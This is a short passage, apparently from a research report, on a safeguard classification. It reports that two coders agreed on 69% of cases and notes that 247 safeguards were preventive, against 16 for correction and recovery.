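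The exact split between types is uncertain. The two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they had both recorded, before resolving their differences. But the gap between 247 preventive safeguards and 16 for correction and recovery is too large for such disagreements to explain.
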